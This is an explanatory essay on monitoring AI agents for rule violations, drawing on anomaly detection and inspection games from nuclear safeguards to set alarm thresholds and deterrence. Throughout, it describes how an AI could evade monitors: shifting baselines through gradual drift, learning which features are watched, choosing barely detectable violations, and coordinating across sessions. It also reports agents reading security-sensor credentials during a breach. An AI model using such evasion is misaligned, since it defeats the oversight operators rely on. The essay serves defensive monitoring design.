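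They also describe how backdoors differ from an AI that has learned to deceive. Such an AI would not necessarily misbehave at a randomly chosen moment. A defence that learns a cleaner copy of the model is also suspect, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception. However, a developer can examine the whole training process and its data, which the defender in the game cannot do.

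### Frozen reference sets

If an operator keeps adding unchecked sessions to the reference set, an AI that changes slowly can shift what counts as normal. Suppose the share of sessions with an export rises by one percentage point a month, from 50% to 60%. Each month differs from the previous one by only one point, a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. The final month differs from a reference set collected before the rise by ten points, or about 0.02 nats. Because that divergence is 100 times larger, an operator who compares against the older set needs roughly a hundredth as many sessions to detect the change.

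In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested a monitor with fixed rules, though not against an opponent. AI agents had written programs for games and simulated services, and the researchers changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. The monitor had learned the usual range of various statistics from 20 normal runs of each program. It missed 5% and 18% of the failures in two arcade games and 0% in a service that adds and removes computing capacity, with false alarms on at most 3% of runs in the unchanged environment.

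The detector did worse in other tests. It missed 61% of failures in office-style applications because the changes affected details it didn't record, and it raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days in a survival game. Even in the three cases where it did well, it raised an alarm for 52% to 69% of the combinations of program and change in which the program still worked. A frozen set of sessions picks up gradual change whether or not the change is harmful. An operator could therefore keep one as a second comparison alongside a current set, and add new sessions to the current set only after someone has reviewed them.

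### Undisclosed features

An AI that doesn't know which features a detector uses has to match normal conduct on every feature the detector might use. Suppose the operator can track 200 features and secretly picks 40 at random, and a violation changes five of the 200. The detector has about a 68% chance of tracking at least one of those five. If the AI knew the 40 and could match normal conduct on them, the chance would be zero.

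The evidence for this measure is indirect. Many of the programs that Cao and colleagues tested had built-in checks, which missed at least half of the failures in four of the five settings. The researchers then added checks on 32 relations between recorded variables, without changing the programs. This removed most of the misses, even when they drew the relations at random. A random selection can therefore work well, so a defender doesn't have to use the obvious features that an AI would expect. But nothing in this test was trying to look normal, and correlated features could reveal which features the defender checks.

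Secrets can also leak. During the July breach, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security sensors. An operator that relies on undisclosed features has to keep the detector's code, settings and alarm history where its agents can't reach them, and should assume that repeated use will reveal something about those features. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the detector works.

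### Dissimilar detectors

An AI has more trouble evading several detectors at once if they fail in different ways. Keenan and colleagues found that other detectors could still catch the backdoored model that had learned to evade Mahalanobis distance. Xu cites a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over several changes to a program. A monitor that kept track of suspicious links between changes helped more than monitors that only saw more of the accumulated history. Adding that monitor to a group of monitors reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

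Using several detectors that read the same record can bring the defender closer to the cap for that record but can't raise it. Raising the cap requires at least one detector to read something the others don't, preferably a record that the agent can't alter. For example, a payment provider's list of refunds shows who received the money, whatever the agent wrote in its own log.

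## Where should an inspector set the alarm threshold?

An AI that knows an operator's alarm threshold can take it into account when deciding whether to break a rule, so the threshold may affect how many violations happen as well as how many the operator catches. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. One player, the inspector, checks whether the other, the inspectee, follows rules that the inspectee may gain by breaking. Researchers first developed these models in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the general problem as a statistical test in which the inspectee can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

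### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have to notice missing material without knowing how someone took it. Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, so it should have 40 kg left. If inspectors measure only 39.6 kg, the difference of 0.4 kg is called *material unaccounted for*. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, define it as

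$$\text{MUF} = I_0 + N - I_1$$

where $I_0$ is the starting inventory, $N$ is the net inflow and $I_1$ is the final inventory. If nothing has gone missing and every measurement is exact, the result is zero, because matter doesn't disappear.

A large enough shortfall raises an alarm however the thief got the material out, so the method covers kinds of theft that nobody has described, unless the thief also falsifies the measurements. The refund shop could similarly compare the refunds it paid with the value of the goods it got back. This would catch an agent that paid fifty small refunds for goods nobody had returned, but not one that leaked customer data, because a leak changes neither total.

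False alarms happen because measurements are imprecise. If the measured shortfall has a standard deviation of 0.3 kg, a plant that has lost nothing will appear to be missing 0.4 kg or more about 9% of the time.

### The best test for a given false-alarm rate

Avenhaus and Zamir first look for the test that detects the most violations at a given false-alarm rate $F$, then use the players' payoffs to choose $F$.

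If the inspector knew exactly what the violation would look like, the *Neyman–Pearson lemma* would give the best test: flag the records whose probability under the violation is highest relative to their probability under honest conduct. But the inspectee chooses the violation and will prefer one that is hard to detect, so the inspector needs the test that does best against the least detectable violation.

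When measurement errors follow a bell curve, the best test adds up the shortfalls from all periods and compares the total with one threshold. Its detection rate is

$$D = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma} - z_F\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the total amount stolen, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total shortfall, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. An honest plant's total exceeds $z_F$ standard deviations with probability $F$.

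For example, suppose a thief takes 3 kg over two periods, half in each. Each inventory measurement has a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the records of inflows and shipments are exact. The measured shortfall in each period then has a standard deviation of 1.41 kg. The total shortfall has the same standard deviation, because the inventory measured between the periods ends one and starts the other, so its error cancels out. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, testing the total detects the theft 42% of the time, however the thief divides it between the periods. Testing each period separately, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each, detects the evenly split theft at most 13% of the time.

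Waiting for the total makes sense only if early detection has no extra value. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a two-period game where early detection does have extra value and the thief can stop halfway. The inspector raises an alarm in the first period if the shortfall is large enough. Otherwise, a larger first shortfall lowers the threshold for the second period. The thief stops if the first shortfall looks too suspicious, but a thief who has already taken more will tolerate a more suspicious shortfall before stopping.

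For a monitor that runs indefinitely, limiting the overall chance of a false alarm makes little sense, because one will happen eventually. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that under certain assumptions the inspector can instead use the average time until an alarm, which should be long when the inspectee is honest and short when the inspectee is not.

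### How much detection does deterrence take?

Suppose an inspectee gets 0 for honest conduct that raises no alarm and −0.5 for a false alarm. An undetected violation is worth 1 and a detected one −4. Honesty then pays $-0.5F$ on average, and a violation pays $(1-D) - 4D$, or $1-5D$. Honesty is at least as good if

$$-0.5F \ge 1-5D, \quad\text{that is,}\quad D \ge 0.2 + 0.1F$$

Without false alarms, a detection rate of 20% would be enough. In general, the detection rate must be at least the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty, which here is 1/(1 + 4) (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

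The inspectee may be able to choose a violation that the detector can't distinguish from honest conduct at all. The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and the condition becomes $F \ge 0.2 + 0.1F$, so deterrence requires alarms in at least 22% of honest cases. The inspector might as well raise alarms at random, since the score contains no information about the violation.

Avenhaus and Zamir's formula for this minimum is $1/(1+b-h)$, where the gain is 1, the penalty is $b$ and the loss from a false alarm is $h$. Their model assumes that an investigation after each alarm reveals what happened.

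A better detector needs far fewer false alarms. The table uses the same payoffs and assumes that scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| How far the violation raises the average score | False-alarm rate needed for deterrence |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 22% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 3.4% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.23% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.006% |

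Deterring violations can therefore require far fewer false alarms than catching most of them. The detector that caught 80% of violations for the operator with a million sessions also raised 10,000 false alarms a month. If its scores follow a bell curve, a higher threshold that catches 20% of violations would raise about 30 false alarms a month.

But the 20% has to apply to the violation the AI would choose. If the AI can find an equally profitable violation that raises the score by only one standard deviation, the operator must accept about 34,000 false alarms a month to maintain the 20%.

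### What false accusations do to the reason to comply

Lowering the threshold makes a violation riskier for an inspectee, but it also makes honesty less rewarding, because honest inspectees face more accusations.

Suppose the inspectee loses 3 instead of 0.5 from a false alarm, perhaps because the inspector suspends the inspectee during a long investigation. The condition for deterrence becomes $D \ge 0.2 + 0.6F$. If the detector can't recognise the violation, the false-alarm rate needed for deterrence rises from 22% to 50%. If the violation raises the score by one standard deviation, the rate rises only from 3.4% to 3.9%. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence much more when the detector is poor.

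More alarms can weaken the incentive to comply. In the one-standard-deviation case with a false-alarm loss of 3, the advantage of honesty is greatest at a false-alarm rate of about 50%. Above that, each further increase harms honest inspectees more than violators. If a false alarm harms an inspectee as much as a detected violation does, a detector that can't recognise the violation gives no reason to comply unless it flags everyone, including those who follow the rule.

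An inspector can limit these costs by investigating before imposing a penalty. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines a different policy of waiting a calculated time after an alarm before acting. In its simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. But waiting also gives a real intruder longer to do harm.

These calculations treat a false accusation as a fixed loss and leave out the possibility that an honest person who is falsely accused might become less willing to cooperate. Avenhaus deliberately ignores moral considerations in a model of fare dodging, but people's sense of fairness could make them more or less compliant than the payoffs predict.

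### The case for announcing the policy

In these models, perfect compliance can't last if the inspector announces nothing. An inspector that was sure the inspectee would comply would stop raising alarms, because it would have no reason to risk false ones. The inspectee could then break the rules safely.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The false-alarm rate makes honesty and violation equally attractive, and the inspectee violates with probability

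$$q = \frac{e}{e+(1-a)s}$$

Here the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation, $a$ from a detected one and $e$ from a false alarm. The detection rate rises $s$ times as fast as the false-alarm rate. Suppose $a$ is 0.5, $e$ is 0.01 and the violation raises the score by one standard deviation. Then $s$ is about 3.8, the false-alarm rate is 3.4% and the inspectee violates in about 0.5% of cases. If the loss from a false alarm is five times as large, the violation rate rises to 2.6%, but the false-alarm rate stays the same because it depends only on the detector and the inspectee's payoffs.

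The inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. The solution in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) relies on the inspector being able to announce openly how likely it is to inspect, while the inspectee, who has promised to comply, can't openly threaten to break that promise. Once the inspector has announced a high enough false-alarm rate, the inspectee has nothing to gain from a violation.

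At a rate of exactly 3.4%, the inspectee expects the same payoff from violating as from complying. In the formal solution it complies anyway, but Avenhaus and Zamir point out that a slightly stricter test makes complying strictly better. At 4%, for example, the inspectee's average payoff is −0.02 if it complies and −0.13 if it violates. With the inspector's payoffs above, announcing the 3.4% rate would reduce the inspector's average loss from about 0.0051 to 0.0003 per case, if the inspectee complied.

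The announcement has to be credible, but once everyone complies, every alarm is false, and the inspector may be tempted to raise the threshold or stop investigating. An operator could make its announcement more credible by fixing the review budget in advance and having outsiders check that reviews take place. According to Avenhaus and Okada, inspectees in various international safeguards systems are told about the procedures beforehand.

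### The case for hiding the threshold

Siri, Ruderman and Dresher (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting*, argue that a known threshold helps a thief, who can choose an amount that will probably stay below it. They modelled a small plutonium plant where a thief could take up to 3 kg, and compared a known threshold with one that the defender draws at random and keeps secret.

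| Alarm threshold | Defender's loss | Average amount stolen | Chance that the thief takes nothing | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and secret | 12.2 | 131 g | 62% | 8.8% |
| Known, at the best fixed value (1.91 standard deviations) | 24.8 | 539 g | 37% | 2.8% |
| Known, at 4 standard deviations | 49.3 | 750 g | 44% | Below 0.1% |

The secret threshold halved the defender's loss compared with the best non-secret one, even after including the cost of extra checks. The last row is close to US practice at the time, when a plant had to shut down and recount its material if the shortfall exceeded four standard deviations.

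This evidence comes from a model of one plant, and the losses assigned to errors were partly subjective. The model also treats the players' interests as completely opposed, so a false alarm that harms the defender counts as a gain for the inspectee. In Maschler's kind of game, a false alarm can hurt both players, which is why both can benefit from an announcement.

Still, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Maschler's inspector announces probabilities but not the outcome of each random draw. The defender that Siri and colleagues describe could also publish the probability of each threshold and hide only which one it drew, because its strategy guarantees the same average result whatever the thief does.

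A random threshold isn't always an improvement. In the example where the violation raises the score by one standard deviation, a fixed false-alarm rate of 3.4% gives a detection rate of 20%. If the inspector instead raises no alarms half of the time and uses a 6.7% false-alarm rate the other half, the average false-alarm rate stays the same, but the detection rate falls to about 16%. Randomness helped at the plutonium plant because the thief could adjust the amount to the threshold, but it doesn't help when the violation has a fixed size and the thief can only decide whether to commit it.

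Hiding when an inspection happens can also help deter violations. Avenhaus describes a facility with a thorough inspection at the end of the year and one earlier inspection. A violator's gain grows until an inspection reveals the violation. If the violator can see when the earlier inspection happens, it can wait and start right afterwards. Assuming error-free inspections, deterrence then requires a penalty of at least half the gain from a full year's violation. If the inspector picks the time at random and the violator can't observe the inspection, a penalty of 37% of that gain is enough.

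An inspector can still plan surprise inspections ahead. In *Unannounced interim inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) studied two inspections within one period and found that fixing both times at the start gave the same payoffs as deciding step by step.

An operator could tell its agents what share of sessions it reviews, but it should prevent them from finding out which ones. Ticket checks in Munich illustrate the risk. The rate of checks roughly matched the theory, in which the chance of a check should equal the fare divided by the fine. But according to a 1997 newspaper report that Avenhaus cites, the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers spotted the inspectors in time.

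### When the inspector has not thought of the violation

So far, the inspector has known which violations are possible, even if it couldn't see which one the inspectee chose. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) defines games in which a player may be unaware that an action exists. This differs from thinking the action is unlikely, because a player can't assign a probability to something it has never thought of.

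Meier and Schipper (2011), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, describe this as a partially ordered set of games. The inspector might plan for a game with two violations, while the inspectee sees a larger game with three. The order is only partial because each player may know of an action that the other has missed.

This can invalidate the threshold calculation. Suppose the inspector knows of a violation that raises the score by two standard deviations, and sets the false-alarm rate at 0.23% to deter it. The inspectee knows of another violation that raises the score by only half a standard deviation. The detector catches just under 1% of these, so with the same payoffs, this violation gives the inspectee an average payoff of about 0.95, compared with almost exactly 0 for honesty. The inspector expects full compliance and gets hardly any alarms that would suggest otherwise.

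Asking the inspectee for information may not solve the problem. Normally, an inspector can be suspicious if an inspectee withholds a document it could easily provide, and this pressure can lead to full disclosure. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* that this may fail when a player is unaware of something. For instance, an operator who has never thought about email recipients can't be suspicious when an agent's report leaves one out.

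An inspector that suspects its list is incomplete has good reason to inspect at random. A random check is equally likely to reach every kind of violation, including ones nobody has described. With the payoffs in the example, randomly checking 22% of sessions would be enough on its own to deter any violation, but the operator would have to check about 222,000 sessions a month. If the penalty were 99 instead of 4, checking 1%, or about 10,000 sessions a month, would be enough.

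These figures apply only if reviewers recognise every violation they look at. If they recognise only half, the share of sessions that must be checked rises from 22% to 50%. If they recognise fewer than 30%, even checking every session doesn't deter violations, because the checks also burden honest inspectees. This is a serious problem for unmodelled actions, which a reviewer may consider routine.

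Broader tests are a less demanding precaution if the unknown violation changes something the inspector can measure, though they also add false alarms. The inspector could sensibly spend most of the review budget on the highest scores and the rest on a small random sample. The sample would probably be too small to deter anyone, but it might reveal violations the inspector can add to its model.

### Do these payoffs suit an AI?

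Inspection games were designed for states, companies and people, who usually have something to lose. Deterrence works on an AI only if the AI knows roughly how likely detection is, takes this into account and prefers to avoid the penalty. An operator can end an agent's session or take away its permissions, but these penalties may not deter an agent whose session is about to end anyway. Retraining the AI on detected violations might teach it to avoid detection instead of violations.

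Agents in different sessions may also share a goal. If they need only one success, the risk of losing a single session is a weak deterrent. With a 20% detection rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would almost certainly go undetected.

Some violations are accidents, which no penalty can deter. Avenhaus reports that including passengers who forget their monthly tickets doesn't change the results of his model much. But an AI may break many rules without realising it, and a threshold chosen for deterrence would miss most of these violations (four out of five at a detection rate of 20%).

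If an AI doesn't respond to the threshold at all, the operator can treat the share of sessions with violations as fixed and weigh its own costs. Avenhaus and Zamir's condition for the inspector's best choice still applies. The operator should lower the threshold until

$$s = \frac{(1-q)\,C}{q\,B}$$

where $q$ is now the base rate, $C$ is the cost of a false alarm and $B$ is the harm that catching a violation prevents. At this point, the cost of a few more false alarms equals the benefit of the extra violations they help to catch.

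Suppose one session in 100,000 contains a violation, each false alarm costs $50, and the operator uses the detector that catches 80% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate. If catching a violation prevents $10,000 of harm, the best threshold produces about 200 false alarms a month and catches 35% of violations. If it prevents $1 million of harm, the best threshold produces about 18,000 false alarms a month and catches 86%. The operator therefore has to estimate both the base rate and the harm, which is difficult for a violation that nobody has described.
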